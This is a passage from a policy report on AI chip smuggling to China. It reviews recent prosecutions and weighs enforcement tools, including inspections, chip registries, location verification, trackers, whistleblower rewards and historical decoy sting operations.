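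Surveillance cameras filmed them doing it. The inspection therefore helped produce some of the most vivid evidence in the case, whether or not the dummies fooled anyone. Most of the other published evidence is false records and encrypted messages about order sizes, Chinese delivery addresses and how to hide the scheme from the compliance team. The Justice Department did not explain in its account how investigators first learned of the scheme. A defence lawyer, David Rybicki, told Fortune (2026) that Supermicro's compliance function had apparently missed it.

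On 8 December 2026 prosecutors announced a superseding indictment, which replaces and expands the earlier one. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and says that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, and its customers. Shao allegedly paid for servers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide the real customers. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) notes that this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

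Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives more detail on the alleged sequence of events. The server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not become a customer because it would fail the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June. In July, Liaw allegedly texted Shao that the company was starting to take orders for certain Nvidia servers, and urged him to order 256 of them quickly.

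Megaspeed has said its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal inquiry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. The new indictment also suggests that Epoch AI's total of alleged chip diversions may be too high, because Epoch AI had treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations as separate cases and some of the same servers may appear in both.

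Sun is the only one of the four to have admitted guilt. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that he pleaded guilty to four counts in October under a deal with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. If the deal includes cooperation, Sun could explain in court what the messages meant, much as an informant would, but only after the servers had gone. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Chang remains at large. Shao is also at large and is believed to be in China.

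### Lui, ALX Solutions and the Florida case

The case against Greg Lui looks more like ordinary trade fraud. Lui owns EarthMade Computer, a technology dealer near Los Angeles. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. The servers in the case were worth more than $300 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

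*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports allegations that in 2023 and 2024, Lui and others bought restricted servers through EarthMade, gave false documents about who would use them, and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies usually charge for moving servers rather than buy them, so the payments are suspicious even without a recorded conversation. Kovar mentions no undercover agent, and no conviction had been reported by early December.

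Investigators also reconstructed the ALX Solutions case, the Los Angeles one mentioned earlier, from records. No decoy is known to have taken part.

Prosecutors accuse Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li of using a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, as a front. They told the court that the scheme sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. According to Gerut, law enforcement disrupted two further attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and another involving 50 H200s. In May 2026 the government was seeking to keep the 50 H200s. The case shows that agents can sometimes stop chips before they leave the country, though it is unclear from public accounts whether an informant, a supplier or a customs check alerted them.

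### Where a decoy seller would have met these schemes

A decoy seller can only meet a smuggler who needs to buy from someone new. By that standard, Lui's alleged scheme is probably the one of the six in which a decoy would have had the best chance. In one transaction Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, which a small front company could plausibly offer. At that size, $300 million of purchases would have taken about 40 orders. The chance of reaching a decoy would have depended much more on the number of dealers Lui used than on the number of orders. If one dealer in twenty were a decoy, as in the earlier example, Lui would have had an 87 per cent chance of reaching at least one by picking a dealer at random for each order, but a 14 per cent chance by buying everything from the same three dealers.

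Hsu might have been harder for a decoy seller to reach. Fox's Houston buyer got at least $60 million of chips from a single American technology company, and a buyer with a supplier like that has little reason to try a stranger. Agents reached the Gatekeeper network later in the supply chain, at a warehouse, where the smugglers depended on outsiders to store and move the goods. Smugglers who are loyal to one seller still need warehouse workers, lorry drivers and inspectors, so undercover agents in those jobs may meet more smugglers than a decoy seller would.

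A decoy seller would almost certainly have attracted no one in the Supermicro case. Liaw and Chang allegedly had all the servers they wanted, because they worked for the company that made them. They lacked a customer whose name would pass the compliance checks. An agent would have had to offer them one, for example by posing as the owner of a respectable trading company willing to place orders for someone else. Such an agent could have answered Liaw's alleged request for a Japanese company to stand in for Megaspeed. This is a decoy buyer, or something close to it, and it works because corrupt insiders have to look outside their company for help.

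According to prosecutors, after the compliance hold on Megaspeed, its orders went back to the same manufacturer under another name. An insider can undo a refusal before the buyer has to approach anyone new. Otherwise, the hold might have been an opportunity for a decoy seller, because a large buyer that loses its supplier has to look for another and may be less choosy than before. A front that opened in March 2025 could have been ready to deal with Megaspeed.

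This limit is serious when measured by value. The Supermicro allegations cover more than four-fifths of the roughly $3 billion of goods in the Supermicro, Lui and Hsu cases. That share may be misleading, since big schemes are more likely to be noticed. Still, if the indictment is right, much of the diversion came from a senior executive at one of Nvidia's direct customers. Huang, however, testified that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer", Oreskovic reports.

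Corrupt insiders could also expose a decoy. If a decoy needs a manufacturer to vouch for it, someone at the manufacturer has to know that it is a decoy. At Supermicro, the natural step would have been to tell the board, which included Liaw.

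## Choosing between inspections, tracking, informants and decoys

A decoy seller would probably have missed the Supermicro scheme, so officials need other tools to catch the largest smugglers. Most of these tools are used to locate the chips, while others are used to investigate the people who buy and sell them. An agency usually needs both kinds of evidence, because a missing server doesn't show who decided to send it to China, and a suspicious customer may not have broken any law yet.

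### Visiting the buyer

BIS can carry out an end-use check before it grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after shipment, to see whether the goods arrived. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) says BIS carried out about 1,000 checks in 2021, 90% of them after shipment. Those checks covered all kinds of dual-use goods and took place the year before the AI chip controls began.

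In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare ten checks on exported chips that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate on-site inspection as highly effective but too labour-intensive for routine use. In the inspections they describe, the company first sends its licence, a list of serial numbers and a plan of its racks. Inspectors then compare a random sample of chips with the list, look for tampered labels and test whether the machines work. Without that test, dummy servers like those in the Supermicro case might pass.

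Inspectors also need to know how many chips a company should have on site. BIS's export records show how many it has bought over the years, which may differ from the number it should have today. The general record-keeping rule doesn't cover inventory logs. Only data centres that BIS has approved in advance under a special programme must keep these logs and report twice a year.

Video inspection is cheaper. An auditor can watch fixed cameras, or direct an employee to carry a camera through the data centre and open whichever rack the auditor names. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as only moderately effective, because a company could stage the scene or replace the live video with an AI-generated one.

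Every inspection of this kind covers only the places a company has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on visits to declared facilities in the 1980s, which Avellar and Grunewald say contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Chip inspectors have a slightly easier job because they can notice when chips are missing, but by then the chips may have been in China for months.

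### Random checks from a registry

The registry that CNAS proposed in 2023 would also record where each exported chip is, so that BIS could check chips at random. Owners would have to report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. A fairly small number of random checks can reveal large-scale smuggling.

Suppose there are S exported chips in the world and smugglers have taken N of them. A chip drawn at random has a probability of 1 − N/S of being where it should be. If inspectors make n draws, the probability that they find nothing wrong is (1 − N/S)ⁿ. To have a probability p of finding at least one smuggled chip, they need to bring that figure down to 1 − p. Solving for n gives:

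n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

CNAS assumed a stock of 1 million chips, 10,000 of them smuggled, and required a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one smuggled chip. The number of random checks needed is ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or −2.303 / −0.01005, which is about 229. Repeating this every six months would take BIS about 460 checks a year, which CNAS rounds to one check for every 2,000 chips.

The number depends mostly on how much smuggling officials are prepared to miss.

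| Chips exported | Chips smuggled | Smuggled chips that pass inspection | Checks needed for 90 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | None | 229 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | None | 2,301 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | None | 2,301 |
| 1 million | 100 | None | 23,025 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | Half | 459 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | Four-fifths | 1,150 |

Sampling is a poor way to enforce CNAS's target of tens or hundreds of smuggled chips a year, because detecting smuggling takes a hundred times as many checks when 100 chips in a million are missing as when 10,000 are.

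The formula assumes that a smuggled chip always fails inspection. The last two rows show what happens when owners deceive the inspectors. If owners can pass inspection for half of the missing chips, for instance by showing replicas, BIS needs twice as many checks. If they can do so for four-fifths and BIS still makes only 229 checks, its chance of finding at least one smuggled chip falls from 90 per cent to 37 per cent.

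Failures of random selection are worse, because extra checks may not fix them. Inspectors who save on travel by checking 229 chips in one data centre learn only about that data centre. CNAS would also allow exemptions for small purchases, such as eight chips or fewer, and lighter checks on trusted cloud companies. The calculation would leave out any chips smuggled from an exempt group. BIS could still concentrate on risky buyers if it selected chips at random within each risk group and calculated the confidence for each group separately. The registry also has to be complete, because inspectors can only select chips that are listed in it.

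"90 per cent confidence" means that the checks would catch smuggling on that scale nine times in ten. How much a clean result should reassure officials therefore depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose they think that either 10,000 chips are missing or none are. If they thought the two equally likely, 229 clean checks would reduce the probability of smuggling to about 9 per cent. If they began 90 per cent sure that chips were missing, they would still be 47 per cent sure after the same checks.

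Inspections would probably find some chips missing at present. If the stock were 10 million and included the 140,000 smuggled chips that CNAS later estimated for 2024, 229 honest checks would find about three missing chips on average. This would add little to what officials already suspect about the scale of smuggling, but each missing chip would lead them to its last registered owner, which is a much better start for an investigation than a national estimate.

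CNAS suggests that owners post the selected chips to one of 30 American commercial offices around the world. Avellar and Grunewald would allow 24 to 48 hours, too little time to bring a chip back from another country, and would begin in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS could lend a replacement while it examines the original. The disruption should be small. CNAS would have one in every 2,000 chips inspected, while a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that an American computing centre replaced about nine in every 2,000 of its processors each year because of faults.

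CNAS estimates that a pilot would cost under $1 million, and a full programme about $11 million a year for 500 inspections or $12 million for 5,000. Nearly all of the annual cost is fixed, mainly for 33 staff, and each extra inspection adds only $200. CNAS says the same programme could handle 30,000 inspections a year, but at $200 for each extra inspection, that would cost about $17 million. The $200 figure is based on posting a single processor in a parcel. The H200s in Operation Gatekeeper came on boards of eight, which are surely harder to remove and post.

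### Timing a signal from the chip

Location verification would use a message, rather than a parcel, to get evidence of roughly where a chip is. The version Avellar and Grunewald describe relies on a cryptographic key inside each advanced chip that lets the chip prove its identity. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip replies using its key, and the server measures how long the reply took.

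Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres between server and chip. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply three milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is within 300 kilometres. It could be in a data centre just over the border in Malaysia, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and would require a round trip of at least 26 milliseconds.

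A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method therefore works best for honest owners who want to show that their chips are where they should be, provided there are landmarks close to their data centres. Avellar and Grunewald warn that people could falsify the timing by manipulating the network or taking control of a landmark. They recommend a dense set of servers near high-risk countries and a registry of where each chip should be. They still rate the method as highly effective, and the cost is low, at under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

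Location verification also can't track chips in the middle of the supply chain, because a chip can't respond to a location check until someone installs it and connects it to a network. It would have missed the Gatekeeper processors while they sat in a New Jersey warehouse. If they had gone on to China and never responded, BIS could have inferred little from that unless owners were required to keep their chips in contact.

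Researchers have built a rudimentary tracking system for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, starting with its Blackwell chips. The dispute is over whether to require tracking. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called one bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, though he has nothing from the company in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

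The bill, the Chip Security Act, was not yet law on 9 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the office of Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill separately since.

The Chip Security Act could now pass faster as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists the Act among three export control bills in the House's final version. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on the package within days.

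Even if the Act passes, it may not make chips transmit their location. The version the committee approved allows about four methods, including timed signals and periodic on-site audits, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone with no legal background, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so a company might have time to prepare. It also notes that the department would have up to a year after enactment, possibly until the end of 2027, to impose the requirement.

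### Trackers hidden in shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to end up in China. Unlike location verification, trackers work while the goods are in transit. They can show which warehouse a forwarder used and when the goods crossed a border, which helps investigators find people who aren't named in the paperwork.

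Tracking devices are cheap compared with the servers, and the law is fairly favourable to their use when the seller cooperates. In United States v. Karo (1984), the Supreme Court held that agents could put a radio beeper in a container with the original owner's consent before the buyer collected it, though they needed a warrant to monitor it inside a private home.

However, agents have to choose which shipment to track in advance, so they need a tip or a suspicious order. They may also lose the trail if someone repacks the goods, as the logistics company in the Supermicro case allegedly did. A tracker that reaches Shenzhen proves the route, but the servers are still in China, and it gives little evidence of who along the way knew the destination. A forwarder can claim to have followed instructions. Trackers therefore work best alongside someone who can hear what the smugglers say to each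 other.

### Screening by sellers and private auditors

Sellers are the first people to meet a new buyer. Avellar and Grunewald want them to use software that searches company filings for hidden links to restricted firms, and to check whether a customer's stated use for the chips fits its usual business. The second check is simple, but it might have raised doubts about the Florida property company alleged to be a front.

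Screening is the only one of these tools that routinely stops a sale before the chips leave. It did so in the case of Zheng, Kelly and English, at no cost to the government. But a buyer who is refused can try another seller, and sellers can't search anyone's phone or monitor the chips after delivery. Screening is also weak against a real cloud company with real customers.

Oversight of chip sales becomes weaker further down the supply chain. A few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply small resellers scattered around the world. Under current rules, Nvidia and the server makers must look into warning signs, but they aren't liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert them. CNAS suggested in 2023 that BIS could require a licence for high-volume exports and normally approve it if the seller visits the customer's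 premises and contractually requires the customer to get a licence before reselling.

Somebody also has to check that sellers do this properly. BIS could accredit private auditors to review customer screening, trace a sample of chips through the paperwork and inspect data centres. This would add inspectors without adding many civil servants. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the research organisation where Grunewald works, has proposed such a system, but none exists yet. An auditor whom the exporter chooses and pays may be reluctant to report problems, so BIS would need to re-inspect some sites itself and withdraw accreditation from auditors who missed problems.

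Avellar and Grunewald rate customer screening and audits of it as moderately effective. They give a low rating to tracing documents because people forge them. Paperwork audits would probably catch careless companies more often than determined smugglers.

### Paying whistleblowers

Insiders know things that an inspector would take months to discover. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay them for reporting export violations to BIS. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a separate House version in April, by 43 votes to 1 according to the unofficial bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). News reports list three chip measures in the December defence text, but not the whistleblower bill, and there is no sign that the full House has voted on it.

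The Senate's bill sets awards at 10 to 30 per cent of the fine the government collects, or $20 million to $60 million on a $200 million penalty. Foreigners, such as a warehouse manager in Johor, could claim them. People could report anonymously through a lawyer, and BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. Employees who lost their jobs for reporting could sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The awards would come out of the fines, so a programme that produced no fines would cost little beyond its administration.

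Some details of the programme would limit its use against smugglers. The award depends on money collected, so a tip about a shell company that can't pay its fine would earn nothing. The bill describes the programme as also rewarding tips that lead to forfeiture, in which the government confiscates property, but the payment clauses mention only fines. Someone whose tip led agents to $50 million of servers might therefore get nothing unless there was also a fine.

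It also excludes information that someone provides at an official's request. In Operation Gatekeeper, agents approached Yuan's employee first, so the employee probably would not have qualified. Nobody can be paid for information obtained by breaking criminal law, so it is unclear whether brokers, who often know the most, could be paid for informing on their partners.

Compliance staff can normally claim an award only if they have told their company and then waited 120 days, although the bill makes an exception if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation. That wait makes sense for accounting fraud, but it's long for goods that smugglers can ship by air. In the Supermicro case, a large part of the alleged diversion took only about three weeks.

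The bill still seems worth passing because paid insiders could expose corrupt executives, and decoy sellers would be useless against them. Insiders can also explain who knew the chips' real destination, which inspections can't show. The main uncertainty is whether anyone will come forward, since BIS can advertise a reward but can't control which smuggling rings have a disgruntled employee.

### Sharing intelligence

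No single agency or company sees a whole smuggling chain. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can see American export filings, while a foreign customs office has the records of what happened next. Comparing the two sets of records might show that a Malaysian importer received 500 servers in March and that a related company shipped 500 heavy "adapters" to Hong Kong in April.

CNAS recommended that the United States help India, Singapore, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and other countries run their own checks on end users, with training from BIS and perhaps trade concessions in return. Local officials can enter a warehouse without asking a foreign ministry for permission. But their governments may be less keen to find violations if doing so would scare off data-centre investors. Intelligence agencies are often unwilling to reveal in court how they learned something, so investigators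 may learn from a secret report where to look, but prosecutors may get no evidence they can use.

Sharing refusals between sellers might be quicker. Nvidia's ban on Megaspeed reportedly came months after the server maker's hold. If BIS had collected such refusals and warned other suppliers, Megaspeed would have had less time to order elsewhere, though an insider could still have helped it.

### What BIS can afford

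BIS has had to police many more goods without a matching increase in funding. CNAS calculated in 2023 that BIS's core budget had risen by only about 2.5 per cent since 2020, after inflation. Congress gave the agency about $191 million for fiscal 2024 and about $235 million for fiscal 2026, to cover licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would fully close the gap, and they also blame outdated technology.

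Staff are probably scarcer than money. In 2025, BIS reportedly had one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer who did nothing but inspect one site every working day would complete about 250 inspections a year. Tools that sellers, auditors or servers operate take up the least BIS time, but they can produce many more leads than the agency can follow up. If 1 per cent of honest owners failed a check because they had mislaid a chip or posted it late, 5,000 inspections would produce 50 false alarms, and each would need an investigator.

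A single decoy operation can occupy several agents for months, and its cost depends largely on whether the agents need real chips on hand. An agency with few agents therefore can't use decoys to search for smugglers at random.

### When a decoy adds something

| Tool | Question it answers | When it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use check | Are the goods at the declared site? | Before a licence, or after delivery | Inspectors' time and travel |
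| Registry with random checks | Are many chips missing, and who last had them? | After delivery | About $11 million to $12 million a year |
| Location verification | Is this chip near where it should be? | Once it is running on a network | Up to $12.5 million a year for servers |
| Hidden tracker | Which way did this shipment go? | In transit | Agents to choose and follow the shipment |
| Seller screening | Is this customer's story plausible? | Before the sale | Staff and lost sales, paid by the seller |
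| Private audit | Did the seller or owner follow the rules? | Before or after delivery | Fees, probably paid by companies |
| Paid whistleblower | What do insiders know? | At any stage, if someone comes forward | 10 to 30 per cent of the fine collected |
| Intelligence sharing | Do records from different places fit together? | Mostly after chips have moved | Analysts and diplomatic effort |
| Decoy seller | What does this buyer intend to do? | Before any chip moves | Agents' time, and possibly real chips |

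An insider or an email to an honest dealer can also reveal what a buyer intends, but an agency can send a decoy when it has neither. For example, a new company in Kuala Lumpur might ask several dealers for forty servers. If its filings are clean, none of its employees wants a reward, and it has bought nothing that anyone could inspect or track, BIS might have to wait until the servers vanish. But if an agent answers one of the company's inquiries, the company has to explain itself to someone who is keeping a record, and it may propose false papers or a delivery to Shenzhen.

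The case for a decoy is weaker once chips have gone missing, because payments and shipping records then usually provide better evidence, as they did in most of the recent prosecutions. A decoy might still help if the last registered owner of the missing chips is looking for more. Agents would already have the owner's name from the registry, so they would not need to spend months waiting for a smuggler to find their shop.

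## How decoys were used against arms, nuclear and Iranian buyers

American agents have posed as sellers of restricted goods since at least the late 1980s. The closest precedent for a decoy chip dealer is the case of Amir Ardebili, an Iranian who bought American military parts online for his government. Agents dealt with him for three years, persuaded him to leave Iran, and filmed him explaining how he got around the law.

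### Amir Ardebili and the office in Yardley

In 2004, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the parent agency of Homeland Security Investigations, set up a fake arms dealership in an office in Yardley, Pennsylvania. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Shadow War* (2010), agents hung military posters, left fake invoices on a desk and installed cameras and microphones. They also created backdated state and tax documents to give the company a false history.

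That April a local factory owner reported an e-mail, supposedly from Dubai, asking for fighter-jet parts. An ICE agent, Patrick Lechleitner, suspected it came from Iran and asked the owner to refer the sender to the Yardley company. By the summer Ardebili, a 29-year-old in the Iranian city of Shiraz who called himself "Alex Dave", was getting price quotes from Lechleitner. Albright, Brannan and Stricker write in *Inventive U.S. Sting Operation Catches Iran-Based Military Equipment Smuggler* that the investigation reportedly began after several American companies sent in tips.

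The referrals probably mattered more than the posters. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA set up as many as 12 front companies in Europe and elsewhere as bases for its spies. It spent hundreds of millions of dollars and then closed all but two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA spy plan for post-9/11 era crumbles* (2008). A former official described the flawed theory as "Build them and the targets will come." Those companies were cover for spies rather than shops, so their failure isn't direct evidence against stings. But a decoy chip dealership would have the same problem if smugglers had no reason to contact it.

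Ardebili readily wrote to the agents but was reluctant to meet them. Lechleitner went to the Dubai Air Show in November 2005 with a British arms dealer who was helping ICE, but Ardebili declined to see them. In 2006 the agents tried a false flag, in which an ICE agent who used the name Darius posed as a Russian broker. Darius had set up another front company, in a Baltic country, because he thought most arms smugglers would avoid dealing directly with Americans. Ardebili had two references for Darius, both of which came from the sting. The British dealer recommended him, and Ardebili understood that he worked with the company in Yardley.

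Ardebili also paid $7,000 for gyroscopes to a third ICE front company, in Boston. His laptop held the names of 300 American companies he had been negotiating with, so he would probably have met a decoy eventually anyway. If only one seller in a hundred were a decoy, a buyer who contacted 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one.

The agents made sure that Ardebili knew the law. In 2006 one of them wrote to him that what they were discussing was "ILLEGAL in US". Ardebili replied that the parts could go to Europe first and then on to Iran, according to court filings quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian arms merchant says 'war is coming'* (2009). The exchange gave prosecutors written evidence that he knew the law and planned to evade it.

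The deal nearly broke down over the deposit. Darius had offered 1,000 phase shifters, tiny chips that help a radar steer its beam, for $90,000. Ardebili haggled, said his transfers kept failing, and proposed a letter of credit from an Iranian bank. The agents had to press him for the deposit, because a real arms dealer would have wanted the money. In 2007 Ardebili finally wired about $3,000 to a bank in Delaware.

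The agents then needed 1,000 phase shifters, which would have taken the manufacturer 10 to 12 weeks to make, at a wholesale price of $100,000. The manufacturer instead offered ten real ones and 990 blanks of the same size and weight, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

Ardebili wanted to meet in Dubai. The agents preferred Tbilisi, in Georgia, whose government wanted American support and agreed to host the sting. ICE paid for his flight. He arrived on 1 October 2007 with his elderly father, whom nobody had expected, and went that evening to a hotel suite fitted with hidden cameras.

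To make their case, the agents wanted Ardebili to admit on tape that he knew he was breaking the embargo, had personally sent every e-mail, had laundered money through foreign banks, and had joined a conspiracy. Darius said that he wrote all his own e-mails and asked whether Ardebili did too. Ardebili said yes, which stopped him from later blaming three years of messages on someone else. When Darius asked about the deposit, Ardebili explained how an exchange in Tehran moved the money, and added that he always told suppliers he was in the United Arab Emirates. Earlier that day, as they waited for Ardebili's plane, the prosecutor had put the odds of success below 50-50.

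Georgian police arrested Ardebili on 2 October, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Secretly-held Iranian admits seeking U.S. military gear* (2009), and Georgia extradited him in January 2008. He pleaded guilty that May to violating arms-export and embargo laws, smuggling, conspiracy and money laundering, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Delaware's *Iranian Arms Procurement Agent to Be Sentenced* (2009). In December 2009 a judge sentenced him to five years, below the 12 to 14 that the sentencing guidelines recommended. He reportedly returned to Iran in 2012, when the United States deported him, according to Iran Watch's *Amir Hossein Ardebili*.

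Ardebili's laptop, which Darius had reminded him to pack, was the most valuable thing he brought to Tbilisi. Agents used it to identify 30 Iranian front companies, 20 brokers and 100 suspect American companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that by May 2010 they had opened 102 investigations, and at least four cases had led to indictments. In three dozen others, prosecutors brought no charges because they couldn't prove that the American sellers knew their goods were going to Iran.

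ICE kept the arrest secret for about two years so that it could use the laptop. According to Export Law Blog, run by the lawyer Clif Burns, the government took over Ardebili's identity and went on negotiating with the companies he had approached. The decoy-seller operation had thus given the government a decoy buyer with years of genuine correspondence. The secrecy harmed Ardebili, who spent nearly two years in solitary confinement under a false name and whose physical and mental health collapsed.

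Whether the operation was worth it is debatable. Ardebili bought roughly $1 million of American equipment a year and had trouble raising a $3,000 deposit. Burns called him a small fish. The jet hired to fly him out of Tbilisi cost $300,000. Albright and colleagues admire the sting but accept that Iran has plenty of people ready to replace Ardebili and that such a roundabout method can easily fail. If the arrest had been the only result, I think few officials would have approved three years of work for it. The laptop is a better justification, though 102 investigations had led to only four indictments after two and a half years.

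Ardebili was on his first trip abroad, and he talked more freely than an experienced smuggler might. Buyers for China have sometimes been just as open. In a case described by Quartz, a man named Tso allegedly asked an undercover agent for false invoices that valued $550,000 worth of microchips at $10,000. He then allegedly told the agent that the chips were going to China, that the money had come from China and Hong Kong, and that his company was a front. A woman he called "Big Sister" said she would carry the chips from Britain to Hong Kong herself.

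The engineer in the Gatekeeper warehouse, by contrast, stopped talking as soon as exports came up. One likely reason is that the engineer needed nothing from the agent, while Tso and Ardebili had to explain why they needed something from the seller, such as a false invoice or a roundabout shipping route.

### Real companies as the front

In the Euromac case, US Customs worked through a real supplier instead of setting up a front company. CSI Technologies, in San Marcos, California, had for years sold the Iraqi government capacitors, which store electrical energy and release it quickly. In the summer of 1988, its president, Jerold Kowalsky, received an Iraqi order with specifications that he thought fitted only a nuclear detonator. He called Customs and the CIA, then played along with the buyers for 18 months. A customs agent, Daniel Supnick, posed as a CSI executive, according to the Los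 Angeles Times' *Fishy Order From Iraq Put Sting in Operation* (1990).

The go-between was Euromac, a small trading company near London run by Ali Daghir, who had Iraqi and British nationality. In September 1989 Kowalsky and Supnick met Daghir and two Iraqi officials at a London hotel, and Supnick recorded the conversation. According to the American indictment, the Iraqis first said the capacitors were for lasers and later for aerospace. The indictment also alleges that Supnick warned that the United States would probably not license the export, and that Euromac's export director, Jeanine Speckman, suggested labelling the carton as air-conditioning units.

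Euromac paid $10,490 in three instalments for 85 capacitors, including 40 of the suspicious kind. CSI shipped those 40 to Heathrow airport in March 1990, and British officials swapped them for dummies in a cargo hangar. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Accuses Iraq in A-Trigger Plot* (1990) reported that police and customs officers moved in as the crate was about to leave for Baghdad.

A London jury convicted Daghir and Speckman in June 1991 of conspiring to export prohibited goods. Daghir got five years and Speckman 18 months. The Court of Appeal quashed both convictions in May 1994. *Thatcher 'knew of Iraq arms sting'* (Connett, 1994) reported that their lawyers had complained of entrapment during the trial. However, the appeal succeeded because the judge had misdirected the jury.

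The prosecution argued that the capacitors were specially designed for a nuclear bomb, but the judge left the jury free to convict if they were designed for any military use. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1994), this mattered because the defence had produced evidence that the capacitors were not for nuclear purposes, even if they might have some other military use. Under the judge's direction, jurors could have treated that evidence as proof of guilt.

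The nuclear claim was also weaker than the jury knew. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had recorded in a file note that it had no evidence linking the capacitors to an Iraqi nuclear programme. The Foreign Office had advised Customs not to base a prosecution on the claim that the capacitors could only be for nuclear weapons. The defence saw neither document at the trial, according to The Independent's *Cleared director loses £1m claim for compensation*. Supnick's recordings could prove what the buyers had said about labels and licences, but not what the capacitors were designed to do.

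Prosecutors in a chip case would have an easier time proving that the item was restricted. BIS defines restricted chips largely by measurable performance, so a court can compare an H200's specifications with the rule without deciding whether the buyer wanted it for missiles or for a chatbot. The destination and the buyer's knowledge would still be in dispute.

CSI dismissed Kowalsky in April 1991, days before he was due to leave for London to testify. He told the Los Angeles Times that major stockholders feared Iraqi retaliation, but the company denied any connection with the sting (*Fear of Iraqis Blamed in Firing*, 1991). A server dealer that took part in a sting would probably have less reason to fear violence, but might worry about what its other customers would think.

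Nobody had to pose as someone else in the case of Asher Karni, an Israeli businessman in Cape Town. In June 2003 a customer in Pakistan, Humayun Khan, asked him for triggered spark gaps, fast electrical switches that can power a machine that breaks up kidney stones or detonate a nuclear weapon. Karni declined after learning that he would need an American export licence, but he replied "WILL DO" when Khan urged him to try another source.

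He ordered 200 switches through a broker in New Jersey. His office told the broker that they were for a hospital in Soweto, but Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005) found no correspondence in which the hospital showed any interest in them.

Meanwhile, an anonymous source in South Africa was passing Karni's plans to American agents. The manufacturer, PerkinElmer, agreed to disable the switches before sending them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Pakistani Businessman Indicted for Trafficking in Nuclear Detonators and Testing Equipment* (2005), agents followed the first 66 switches in October 2003 to South Africa, then through the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. American and South African officers searched the broker's office and Karni's on the same day in December. On 1 January 2004, agents arrested Karni at Denver airport when he arrived for a skiing holiday. He pleaded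 guilty to five felonies, including conspiracy, and agreed to cooperate.

The investigation took about five months from the tip to the searches, far less than the Ardebili sting, because Karni had already chosen his supplier and the agents didn't need to win his trust. But it depended on the luck of receiving a tip. Seema Gahlaut, an export control researcher, thought there was a fifty-fifty chance that nobody would have discovered the deals without the tipster.

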